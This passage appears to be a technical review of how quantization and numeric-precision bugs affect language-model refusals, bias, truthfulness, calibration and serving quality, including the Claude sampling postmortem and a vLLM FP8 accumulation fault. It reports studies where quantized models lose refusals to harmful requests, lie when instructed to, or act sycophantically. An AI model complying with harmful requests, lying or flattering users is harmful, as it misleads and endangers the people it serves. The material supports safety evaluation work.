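Gemma-2-9B is the clearest example of outlier-crushes-safety, although its PCR of 100% is based on only three flips, all of which disappeared with separate scales. The evidence for outlier-as-safety is much weaker. The protocol defines low PCR as below 30%, but the lowest reported score was 40%, for Mixtral-8x7B. Qwen2.5-7B is the paper's main example, but its PCR on the larger AdvBench set was 74%, which counts as high. On that set, rounding only the ordinary channels flipped 75.1% of its refusals, compared with 16.1% for rounding only the outlier channels. This suggests that its refusals depend mostly on ordinary channels, yet group scales hardly helped, possibly because a group of 64 can still contain an outlier.

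PCR alone does not show which repair a model needs either. Three models with similar PCRs were prescribed different repairs: group scales for Yi-1.5-9B (50.0%), two 16-bit layers for Qwen2.5-7B (54.5%), and fifteen 16-bit layers for Phi-3.5-mini (55.6%). Scores from 20 prompts can also vary widely. When the researchers repeatedly drew 20 AdvBench prompts for Mistral-7B, the middle 90% of its scores ranged from 0% to 100%. PCR did predict whether finer scales would help on new prompts, but choosing a repair by trying a few on the actual model seems safer.

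### Repairs

Although the score has weaknesses, the repairs worked well for several models. The table shows ConditionalFlip on AdvBench before and after the prescribed repair. Recovery is the share of flips that the repair removed.

| Model | Cache | Repair | Extra cache memory | Before | After | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 bits | Layers 0–1 at 16 bits | 7% | 90.3% | 1.9% | 97.8% |
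| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | Group scales | 3% | 91.8% | 2.7% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | Group scales | 3% | 51.6% | 7.6% | 85.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | Layers 0–14 at 16 bits | 47% | 43.8% | 6.9% | 84.2% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | Group scales | 3% | 19.9% | 5.4% | 72.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | Group scales | 3% | 15.2% | 7.3% | 52.0% |

Which layers are kept at 16 bits matters more than how many. In Qwen2.5-7B, protecting layer 0 alone removed 94.0% of the flips, whereas protecting the two layers that receive the most attention (5 and 22) removed 1.5%. Protecting more layers can even increase the number of flips, which rose from 3 with layers 0 to 2 at 16 bits to 30 when layer 3 was added. Xu and colleagues suspect a mismatch where 16-bit layers feed into quantized ones, but they did not test this.

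Zhang independently found a similar fix for Qwen's maths performance, which keeps only layer 0 of the cache at 16 bits. This uses one twenty-eighth more cache memory, and vLLM has a setting for it.

A better quantization method can also help without any diagnosis. KIVI, which gives each key channel its own scale, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's flips from 90.3% to 13.8% at 4 bits and Llama-3.1-8B's from 58.1% to 17.6% at 2 bits. DeepSeek-7B's flips fell only from 85.3% to 66.4% at 2 bits, although its high PCR had suggested a large benefit. Rotating the keys and values before rounding eliminated Gemma-2-9B's flips at 2 bits but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

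The procedure also worked on OLMo-2-7B, a model from a family the researchers had not used to develop the procedure. Group scales cut the model's flip rate on 200 AdvBench requests from 58.0% to zero. The usual 20 prompts had produced no flips in the sensitive layer, so the researchers had to use all 63 of their own prompts to compute the score.

A system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests reduced Mistral-7B's flips at 4 bits from 15.2% to 0.6%. It also seems to have made the 16-bit model much stricter, since the reported interval implies about 510 refusals instead of 328. Wider margins in favour of refusal would explain why so few of those refusals flipped. At 2 bits, the same prompt increased flips in four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, where they rose from 58.1% to 74.4%.

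### How silent is the failure?

Xu and colleagues describe the loss of refusals as silent because perplexity does not reveal it. This is wrong for Qwen2.5-7B, whose perplexity rose from 6.52 to 1,803 at 6 bits, an increase that anyone measuring it would notice. The paper reports a 1,803-fold increase, but 1,803 is the perplexity itself, and the actual increase was about 277-fold.

Qwen's other abilities failed as well. At 8 bits, the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 59.9%, while almost no refusals flipped. At 4 bits, it refused 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 4.8%. FP8 also ruined its maths in Zhang's tests, though on different hardware and a later version of vLLM. An operator who ran any ordinary quality test would probably have rejected these caches, but one who monitored only speed might have accepted them. In a test where Qwen checked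 text drafted by a smaller model, refusals fell to zero at both 4 and 3 bits, while the share of drafted tokens it accepted changed from 38.8% to 23.5% at 4 bits and 43.4% at 3 bits.

With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B complied with 50 of the 328 requests it had refused at 16 bits, while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The paper uses this as its main example of a silent failure. Its ConditionalFlip score of 15.2% counts only changes from refusal to compliance. About 44 replies must have changed the other way, because Mistral still refused 322 of the 520 requests with the 4-bit cache. The overall refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 61.9%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

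Ordinary label noise inflates the measure in the same way, especially when a model refuses only some of the requests. With an 8-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B's perplexity did not change, but the model complied with 12 of the 120 HarmBench requests it had previously refused, so ConditionalFlip was 10%. It also refused about 8 requests it had previously complied with, so the refusal rate fell by little more than one point. Xu and colleagues got identical results with three random seeds, but this is little evidence about noise because greedy decoding makes no random draws. They also repeated the test with sampled replies but report no comparison between two sampled 16-bit runs, which would have shown how many labels change without quantization.

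The measure can also understate damage, because the classifier tends to label garbled text as refusal. At 3 bits, rounding only Llama-3.1-8B's keys flipped 18 refusals, while rounding both keys and values flipped 8. On the 16 requests that flipped only when the keys alone were rounded, replies averaged 1,137 characters with rounded keys and 76 with both rounded. The replies with both rounded were also much less coherent.

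Refusal rates give a better test of whether perplexity is a useful warning. The table compares four models at 3 bits.

| Model | Perplexity, 16 bits → 3 bits | AdvBench refusal rate | Refusal of safe XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.30 → 6.66 | 91.9% → 74.6% | 2.0% → 2.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.22 → 7.04 | 63.1% → 63.5% | 7.2% → 9.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.73 → 11.72 | 99.0% → 98.3% | 16.4% → 20.0% |
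| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.43 → 30.96 | 93.1% → 96.3% | 7.6% → 30.4% |

Yi-1.5-9B had the smallest rise in perplexity, 26%, and was the only model to lose many refusals. This is the study's best evidence for a loss of safety that is fairly hard to notice, since new refusals did not offset the lost ones. The rise in perplexity is still a warning sign, but it doesn't show what kind of damage to expect. Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose almost fivefold, and it refused more requests of both kinds.

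The Yi result is slightly less certain because the paper describes a keyword matcher, adapted to Yi's unusual spacing, alongside the WildGuard classifier. If any of the labels came from the keyword matcher, a change in wording could account for part of the drop. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured such an effect in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, though they deleted 70% of the cache instead of rounding it. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate fell from 98.0% to 80.5% by keyword count but stayed near 99% according to a classifier. A human agreed with the classifier on 53 of 56 replies where the two methods disagreed.

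### Independent tests and newer models

The closest independent test found no clear loss of safety. In *Technical Report 145*, Kadadekar (2026) compared FP8 e4m3 and 16-bit caches in vLLM on two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeping the weights at 16 bits. No model's safety changed significantly. Across the three, 80 answers became less safe with the FP8 cache and 65 became safer. Neither larger batches nor contexts of up to 2,048 tokens made the FP8 cache measurably worse.

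Kadadekar also tested whether the safety scores stayed within 3 percentage points of the originals. The Llama models passed, with drops of 0.4 and 0.6 points, but Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with a drop of 3.1. These scores also cover bias and truthfulness, which could make a change in refusal look smaller. On the 100 AdvBench requests alone, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score fell by 6 points, the same drop that Xu and colleagues found for the 7B model in the same format. Both samples are small, but together they suggest a modest weakness in Qwen2.5 models rather than a general problem with e4m3.

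Researchers disagree about the cause of that weakness. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou argue in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* that a model's post-training recipe, not its architecture, determines whether refusal is concentrated or spread out. Zhang traces Qwen's failure under FP8 to the large constant in its keys, which is already present in the base model. DeepSeek applied the same reasoning distillation to Qwen and Llama base models, and only the Qwen versions collapsed. Because the later training was the same, this result favours Zhang's explanation for Qwen, although the comparison used maths problems.

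Newer models may not follow the same order. *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, from the newsletter localbench, used KL divergence to measure how far 8-bit and 4-bit caches in llama.cpp shifted the models' predictions. Gemma was sensitive to the rounding and Qwen was not, the reverse of what Xu and colleagues found for Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5-7B. The two results are not directly comparable, because the newsletter did not measure refusal and llama.cpp now rotates the vectors before rounding them. They are still a reason not to assume that a bit width that is safe for one generation of a model family is safe for the next.

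## Bias, truthfulness and other trained dispositions

Developers train chat models not only to refuse harmful requests but also to avoid stereotypes, admit when a question has no answer, and be no more confident than their accuracy justifies. If quantization can change whether a model refuses a request, it can presumably change these behaviours too. Studies so far find that many answers change at 4 bits, but the changes often go in both directions, and whether the overall score rises or falls can depend on the scoring method.

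### Answers that change between biased and unbiased

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, tested ten chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and five quantized builds of each, on 13 bias datasets. The model chooses from fixed options in nine datasets and writes freely in the other four, where the classifier Llama Guard 3 labels its replies. On some datasets, many responses switched between biased and unbiased after quantization even though the total bias score did not change significantly. This happened to 13% to 14% of responses on two fixed-option datasets and 21% on FMT10K, a set of five-turn conversations.

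The 21% figure may be too high because it depends on the classifier, Llama Guard. A graduate student checked 400 of Llama Guard's labels on three other datasets. Where it flagged a change between the original model's reply and the quantized model's, the student agreed only 64% of the time.

Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones, as the account of decision margins predicts. To test whether uncertainty causes these changes, Hua and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B to be more or less certain about a set of questions and then rounded it to 4 bits. The less certain the model was before rounding, the more of its answers changed.

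The study found no general drift towards bias. After correction for multiple tests, 11.4% of the total scores changed significantly, and about as many rose as fell. 8-bit quantization changed 2% of the scores, and 4-bit quantization changed 9% to 13%. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

Bias can also change in opposite directions for different social groups while the total stays stable. In one build, biased answers about men rose by 18.6 percentage points, and in another, biased answers about short people fell by 14.1. The first figure comes from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and the second from a 14-billion-parameter one, although the paper describes them as a range within one model. The second figure is also a net change of only nine answers out of 64. Averaged over all models and builds, the two shifts are 1.6 and 1.1 points. A given build probably affects groups differently,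 but these figures don't show which groups a new build would affect.

### Answering when the right answer is "unknown"

BBQ, a bias test that several of these studies use, includes questions that cannot be answered from the accompanying passage. For example, a passage might mention an old man and a young man, and the question might be which of them struggled with a phone. The correct answer is "unknown". Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, put 12,148 such questions to three models at five precisions, with five random seeds each. The average share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits.

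The table shows the share of questions on which a model never gave the stereotyped answer at 16 bits but gave it at least once in five runs after rounding. It also shows the rise in perplexity.

| Model | New stereotyped answers, 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Perplexity rise, 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 10.2% |
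| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 10.5% | 83.3% |

This count can only go up, because it starts from questions with no stereotyped answers. A second set of five runs at 16 bits, which Rath and Maliakkal did not do, would probably also have produced a few stereotyped answers. The 8-bit column gives a rough idea of this noise, and the 4-bit and 3-bit figures are well above it. At 3 bits, the reported averages imply that the affected questions got the stereotyped answer in about nine runs out of ten, rather than only occasionally.

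In Rath and Maliakkal's totals, the share of "unknown" answers fell by 13.3 points, while the share of stereotyped answers rose by 6.7 points, from 17.5% to 24.2%. BBQ has only three options, so the share naming the other person must have risen by 6.6 points. The lost "unknown" answers therefore split about equally between the stereotyped and the opposite choice. The models clearly became worse at withholding judgment. Rath and Maliakkal conclude that they fall back on stereotypes from their original training text, but the nearly even split looks more like guessing.

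Hua and colleagues also used BBQ, but their results can't confirm or contradict this finding because they scored each option by the probability of its text, which gave the "unknown" option almost no probability to begin with.

### Stereotypes, fairness, toxicity and sentiment

*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning et al., EACL 2026) compared seven quantization settings on two chat models and two reasoning models. When the models had to produce an answer, quantization tended to make stereotyped answers slightly more common. On ambiguous BBQ questions, Llama-3.1-8B's bias score rose from 3.8 to 7.0 with 4-bit AWQ and to 13.0 with 3-bit AWQ. Qwen2.5-14B's score changed little, from 2.2 to 1.6 with 4-bit AWQ and 2.2 with 3-bit AWQ.

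Tests based on the probability of whole sentences seemed to show the opposite, because quantized models had a weaker preference for stereotyped sentences. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that these models gave lower probabilities to both the stereotyped sentences and their alternatives. They attributed the apparent improvement to greater uncertainty rather than less bias.

They also conclude that quantization harms fairness, but the results of one of their tests are too erratic to be strong evidence. It uses 200 prompts to measure the gap between men and women in predictions of high income. For Llama, the gap was 6.1 points at full precision, 0.6 with 8-bit AWQ and 13.8 with 8-bit GPTQ. The trend was clearer in a separate test, where models could choose between social groups or decline to choose. Models declined less often under stronger quantization, which fits the loss of "unknown" answers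 on BBQ.

The largest change was a drop in toxicity. The 4-bit GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-14B produced toxic text on 25.6% of prompts, down from 56.5%, although its MMLU score fell by only half a point. This may not be a safety gain, because the prompts were meant to elicit toxic text, so a build can score better by following instructions less well. Sentiment changed much less, and toxicity gaps between social groups stayed about the same.

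All three bias studies found that quantizing weights to 8 bits usually changes little and that quantizing to 3 or 4 bits changes more. At 4 bits, Hua and colleagues found no consistent direction of change, while Marcuzzi and colleagues found a slight rise in stereotyped answers. None of the studies reports how much results vary across repeated 16-bit runs, although Rath and Maliakkal could have estimated this with their five seeds. Hua and colleagues and Marcuzzi and colleagues used randomization tests, which account for the choice of questions but not for differences between runs. Those differences are unlikely to explain a 31-point fall in toxicity, but they could explain some of the smaller changes.

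### How the scoring method can reverse the result

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, checked the measuring methods themselves. They tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters at 16 bits, at 8 bits with a method called LLM.int8(), and at 4 bits with NF4. They write the measured change as

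measured change = true change + change in measurement error.

An error can create a false effect or reverse the sign of a real one only if it changes with precision, but even an error that is the same at both precisions can make a real effect look smaller.

Their clearest example uses HaluEval, where a model chooses between a correct answer and an invented one. Cloze scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Lettered scoring lists the answers as A and B and compares the probabilities of the letters. Quantizing SmolLM2-1.7B to 4 bits raised its accuracy by 9.8 points when cloze scoring used the average probability per token, and by an insignificant 0.8 points when it used the total probability. Under lettered scoring, accuracy fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when averaged over both orders of the answers.

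The two methods disagree partly because quantization changes how often a model picks the first option regardless of content. NF4 changed this rate significantly in all eight models, raising it in five and lowering it in three. This does not fully explain the disagreement, which persisted after Abbas and colleagues put every answer in every position. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured by the two methods had a correlation of only 0.10, whereas noise alone would have limited it to about 0.77.

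The scoring format also matters for the BBQ results. At full precision, Llama-3.2-1B chose "unknown" on 0.6% of ambiguous questions under cloze scoring and 47.8% under lettered scoring. Rath and Maliakkal asked for a letter, so a change in letter preference could account for part of the decline they found.

Abbas and colleagues checked for noise. Three repeated NF4 runs gave identical output, and regrouping the questions into different batches changed at most 0.4% of choices. Under LLM.int8(), regrouping changed 0.8% to 6.4% of choices, which was 57% to 119% of the number that changed when the models went from 16 to 8 bits. Much of the apparent effect of this 8-bit method may therefore come from batching. This happens because LLM.int8() rounds activations, so the result does not apply to builds that round only the weights, such as the 8-bit builds of Rath and Maliakkal.

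### Truthfulness

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception. Fu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Quantized but Deceptive?*, found small losses on its multiple-choice version at 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 38.6% to 36.5% with AWQ and 36.3% with GPTQ, a net loss of 18 or 19 questions. Its free-form answers were about as truthful as before (60.1% before quantization, 59.6% and 59.2% after). At 2 bits, multiple-choice accuracy fell to between 30.6% and 31.9%. Abbas and colleagues found no significant change on TruthfulQA in any of their eight models at 4 bits under cloze scoring.

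The choice of quantization method matters here, as it does for refusal. Fu and colleagues also asked models to judge simple statements true or false. On pairs of statements joined by "and", Qwen2.5-14B scored 91.8% at full precision, 93.4% with 4-bit GPTQ and 73.7% with 4-bit AWQ.

The word "deceptive" in the paper's title refers to a different test, in which Fu and colleagues told quantized models that they were dishonest assistants that always lie. The models often gave false answers, although their activations still distinguished true statements from false ones. Because the models were following an instruction, the result doesn't show whether they lie without being asked to. It would be evidence of harm from quantization only if the 16-bit models resisted the same prompts better.

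Quantization can make models invent facts much more often than TruthfulQA results suggest. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) measured how often Qwen models name software packages that do not exist when writing shell commands. At 4 bits, the rate rose from 53.6% to 98.8% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model on one dataset, but fell from 34.0% to 10.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on another. The increases at 8 bits were moderate.

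### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

Abbas and colleagues compared this error before and after quantization for eight models on five datasets at two precisions. Of the 80 changes, 11 had 95% intervals that excluded zero, compared with about four expected by chance, and six of those 11 were improvements. In 68 cases, they could rule out a change larger than 0.03.

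The largest loss, a rise of 0.154 in SmolLM2-135M's error on a set of yes/no questions at 4 bits, was misleading. The model was barely better than guessing at either precision, and quantization cut its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, when the correct share was 62%. Once Abbas and colleagues corrected for this shift towards "no", the 4-bit error was slightly lower than the error at full precision.

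Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models*, report that reliability peaks at 4 bits among models that take up the same total number of bits, such as a 16-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 4-billion-parameter model at 16. Reliability mainly means how well a model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The result helps someone choose which model to fit into a given amount of memory, but it does not show that rounding a particular model improves it. Ayadi and colleagues also compared Llama-3-8B with its own rounded versions on questions with typos, slang and similar noise, and several 4-bit builds had more informative uncertainty than the original. These results give little sign that 4-bit rounding generally harms calibration.

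### Recognizing danger and acting on it

A build might keep its behaviour on a test while its internal basis for that behaviour weakens. *Silent Alarm* looks for this with a Jacobian lens, a method that estimates from a model's activations which words it is disposed to produce later. The researchers read each model just before it began its reply and counted safety-related words among the top 100 at every layer. If T is the total count for a prompt, their score is

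SafetyAUC = P(T for a random dangerous prompt > T for a random safe prompt).

A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The safe prompts contain alarming words but ask for harmless things, so vocabulary alone is not enough to separate them from the dangerous ones. The table compares 16-bit models with 4-bit NF4 builds on this score and on the share of 313 dangerous prompts that got a harmful reply.

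| Model | SafetyAUC, 16 bits | SafetyAUC, 4 bits | Harmful, 16 bits | Harmful, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.975 | 0.975 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 0.973 | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 0.969 | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 0.854 | 20.4% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 0.979 | 34.5% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-4B without its refusal direction | 0.593 | 0.679 | 90.4% | 87.5% |

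At 8 bits, SafetyAUC changed by no more than 0.011 in any model. At 4 bits, it fell clearly only in Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, and that model's harmful replies did not increase.

*Silent Alarm* nevertheless names increased compliance on dangerous prompts as the main weakness of quantized models. It bases this claim on a second score, which counts words associated with complying with a request. These words became relatively more common on dangerous prompts in all three ordinary Qwen3 models at 4 bits. Yet none gave more harmful replies, and all three refused slightly more often. *Silent Alarm* notes that polite refusals use many of the same words, so the second score is hard to interpret.

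A high SafetyAUC does not guarantee safe replies. The model with extra safety training separated dangerous from safe prompts almost perfectly, but the grader still marked a third of its replies as harmful. Some of those labels may be wrong, because the model tends to warn the user and then offer an alternative, which the grader can mistake for compliance. Even if they are, SafetyAUC alone could not have predicted the behavioural score.

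Such a reading is most useful after a behavioural test has found a problem. If a build refuses less and its SafetyAUC has collapsed, it has probably stopped distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones. If the score is intact, the fault more likely lies between recognizing danger and refusing. This evidence is only correlational, and confirming the cause would require changing the activations or restoring individual layers to full precision.

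### Distress, sycophancy and conduct as an agent

In August 2026 a researcher preregistered a test of whether quantization changes how often a model expresses distress or chooses to leave a conversation. The plan compares Qwen3-4B at 16, 8, 4 and 3 bits. In one part the model can use a tool to end the conversation, and in the other a user rejects its work six times in a row. Each prompt is sampled ten times at each precision, so the analysis can compare differences between precisions with the ordinary variation at a single precision. The analysis also sets aside builds whose text has degraded badly, since a judge could mistake incoherence for distress. The plan reports no results, because the experiments had not begun when it appeared.

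Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by dropping a correct answer when a user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) included Qwen3-4B at both 4 and 16 bits to check whether quantization explained its results. In the multiple-choice tests, however, the two versions went through different experiments, so the design does not isolate the effect of precision.

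None of the studies in this section compares unprompted deception across precisions, or whether a model follows its operator's instructions when a user contradicts them. They also don't test whether a software agent stays within its permissions over a long task. The agent results described earlier concern programming success and invented tools, and an agent could do well on both while ignoring its operator's limits. Masud and Shefa's experiment with a trained animal preference suggests that quantization could strengthen or weaken such dispositions, depending on the build.

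## Precision bugs found in production systems

The experiments so far compare working software at different precisions. A server can also give worse answers because its software handles numbers incorrectly, even if its operator never chose a lower precision. An operator who quantizes a model chooses to accept some rounding error and can test the build before switching to it. A precision bug makes the program compute something its developers did not intend, and usually nobody knows to test for it.

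In *Smaller, faster, safer*, the hosting company Cloudflare describes the number formats it deliberately chose for two open models. It stores the KV cache of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in FP8. For GLM 5.2, it reads prompts with FP8 weights and writes replies with INT4 weights, because each format is faster at that task. Benchmark scores moved by at most one point in either case. The published checks cover knowledge, maths and tool calls, but not refusal.

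### How Claude's most likely token disappeared

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three separate faults, one of which arose from a precision mismatch.

That fault affected Claude on TPUs, Google's AI chips. After computing a probability for every possible next token, the server keeps only the most probable tokens, typically enough for their probabilities to total 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. Each model is spread over many chips, so the server has to sort probabilities stored on different chips.

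The server computed these probabilities in BF16. The part of a TPU that handles such operations works natively in FP32, so by default the compiler, XLA, converts some of them to FP32 to save time. As a result, steps that should have agreed on the most probable token were working at different precisions, even though nobody had lowered the precision of any step. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4003. In FP32 the first is ahead, but BF16 rounds both to 0.4004, so a step that works in BF16 could put the second one ahead. Because of such disagreements, the most probable token sometimes dropped out of consideration.

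Anthropic first noticed the missing token in December 2024, in replies generated at temperature 0, and added a workaround for that case. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), the company removed the workaround and deployed new sampling code meant to fix the mismatch itself.

The workaround had been hiding another fault in approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing errors among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the top token. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

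The top-k fault was potentially much more harmful than the mismatch it replaced. The mismatch should matter mainly when the leading tokens have nearly equal probabilities, but the top-k fault could remove a token however far ahead it was, including one that would have begun a refusal. The model might still refuse in other words, and the postmortem does not report whether any refusals were lost.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the code back there too, as a precaution. To fix the fault permanently, Anthropic switched to exact top-k, which was no longer as slow as it once was, and ran some additional operations in FP32. These changes made the servers slightly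 less efficient.

### Why the checks missed it

The other two faults made this one harder to find. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how requests were distributed. On 25 August, a configuration error began inserting out-of-place tokens, such as Thai characters in an English reply. Sonnet 4 may therefore have had all three faults at once, while many users saw none of them. An early status notice, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, attributed the problems with Opus 4.1 to a single software rollout.

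Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and a trial on a small share of traffic. Its evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark that scores only the final answer will miss a wrong token if the model corrects itself later. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where the faults appeared. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations, and it promised to develop more sensitive ones and run them continuously on production servers.

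InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes an outside programmer who criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code at a time. The criticism seems fair, since approximate top-k can be compared with an exact sort without a language model, and the results have little noise. But such a test could still have passed, because the fault depended on batch size and the surrounding operations.

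Anthropic also denies in the postmortem that it serves a worse model when it is busy: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The three faults don't contradict this, but the statement doesn't specify the precision at which Anthropic stores Claude's weights or KV cache. It also doesn't cover changes made for other reasons. For example, Anthropic placed undisclosed limits on some AI-research requests to its Fable 5 model in June 2026 and withdrew them after two days, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026).

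Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced similar complaints in the spring of 2026 to three changes in the company's products, none of which involved arithmetic. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, one had a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and one told the model to write less. The software that runs the models was unaffected. Complaints about worse answers are therefore weak evidence of a precision fault until someone finds the cause.

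### Lost partial sums in vLLM's FP8 attention

Anthropic did not publish the size of the quality loss from its sampling fault, but Kübler and colleagues measured the loss from a fault in vLLM's FP8 attention. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, they hid a fact in a text of 128K tokens and asked the model to find it. Accuracy was 91% with BF16 and 13% with FP8. After they corrected how the chip added numbers, FP8 accuracy rose to 89%. Both FP8 tests used 8-bit numbers, so the faulty addition accounts for 76 of the 78 lost points. At most about two points came from FP8 itself, and that difference could be noise.

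The fault is in the last step of attention, the weighted sum of the stored values. With 128K tokens, each output number is a sum of about 128,000 products. Nvidia documents that Hopper's matrix units keep such sums in FP32, but in practice they keep fewer digits. DeepSeek had met the problem while training a model in FP8, and its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that the chip takes 32 products at a time, shifts them to line up with the largest, keeps the highest 14 bits of each and drops the rest. A later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), describes the running total as a 22-bit number with 13 fraction bits, compared with 23 fraction bits in FP32.

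A simplified example shows why errors are worst on long inputs. With 13 fraction bits, a total between 1 and 2 can change only in steps of 1/8,192, or about 0.00012. If the total is 1 and the next term is 0.0001, the chip cuts the term off and the total stays at 1. After 10,000 such terms, the total is still 1 when it should be 2. The real chip loses less because it adds products in groups. But cutting digits off always moves a number closer to zero, so when the terms have the same sign, the losses build up instead of cancelling. Kübler and colleagues report drastic errors once a sum has 100,000 terms or more, so a test with short prompts would not have revealed the fault.

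The correction, two-level accumulation, regularly moves the partial sum into a true FP32 register, a small store inside the chip. In the example, the chip would first add 100 of the small terms together to get 0.01, which is large enough to change the total when added to it. DeepSeek had used the same correction in training, moving the sum after every 128 products.

The extra registers slow down prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt. The slowdown depends on how many numbers each attention head handles. For heads with 64 or 128 numbers, Kübler and colleagues recovered part of the speed by changing how the software divides the work, and Llama-3.1-8B still read long prompts slightly faster with FP8 than with BF16. For heads with 256 numbers, as in the small Gemma model they tested, FP8 took about 1.6 times as long as BF16 to produce the first token on long inputs. A proposed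 change would recover the lost speed by moving the sums less often.

vLLM turns the correction on by default, but users can switch it off to gain speed, and Kübler and colleagues advise extensive accuracy tests for anyone who does. Nvidia's newer B200 chips do not have the problem. Besides the choice of format and scales, the chip, the software version and a speed option can therefore change how well an "FP8 cache" works on long inputs.

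### Other faults reported in 2026

*EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors from the public bug reports of vLLM and SGLang, another popular server program. A silent error lowers the quality of the program's answers without any warning. The paper attributes 19.4% of the causes in the 70 resolved cases to numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the program's logic. The rest were faults in the serving software, the model's code or kernels, and some of those also involved number formats. The table shows four cases from the paper's test set.

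| Program | Model | Cause | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | e5-mistral-7b | A running sum in BF16 accumulated errors | Results differed from the reference program |
| vLLM | ERNIE 4.5 | Part of the model used the wrong number format | Lower accuracy |
| vLLM | Qwen3 in NVFP4 | Numbers overflowed in the NVFP4 kernel | Lower accuracy |
| SGLang | Llama 1B in FP8 | The program loaded 16-bit weights without quantizing them | Lower accuracy |

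Anyone who benchmarked the NVFP4 build before the repair would have blamed some of the loss on 4-bit rounding when the fault had caused it. A large loss can also have nothing to do with precision. Gemma 3 lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on a common-sense test in vLLM because the program limited every layer to nearby tokens, when only some layers should have had that limit. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause.

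Gu and colleagues also propose a way to tell a fault from ordinary rounding. They run the same input through the suspect program and a trusted reference program at low precision, and through the reference again in FP32. For each component of the model they compute

error ratio = (distance of the suspect output from the FP32 output) / (distance of the reference's low-precision output from the FP32 output).

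A ratio near 1 means that low precision explains the whole error. In correct components, 99% of the ratios were below about 1.4 with both BF16 and FP8. In the faulty components of the test set, they ranged from 3.1 to 1,094. The method depends on a sound reference, because if both programs lose digits in the same way, the ratio stays near 1 and the fault goes unnoticed.

*FP8, KV Cache Quantization, and the "!!!!" Bug* (viplismism, 2026) describes a vLLM server whose model, Qwen3-VL, printed only exclamation marks. With one setting, vLLM computed the FP8 cache's scale from the first request it received and never updated it. If the largest key in that request was 5, the scale was 5/200, or 0.025, and the largest number the cache could hold was 448 × 0.025 = 11.2. If a later request had keys up to 20, for instance from an image, every key above 11.2 was cut to 11.2. According to viplismism,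 an engineer, so many values became identical that a later calculation failed.

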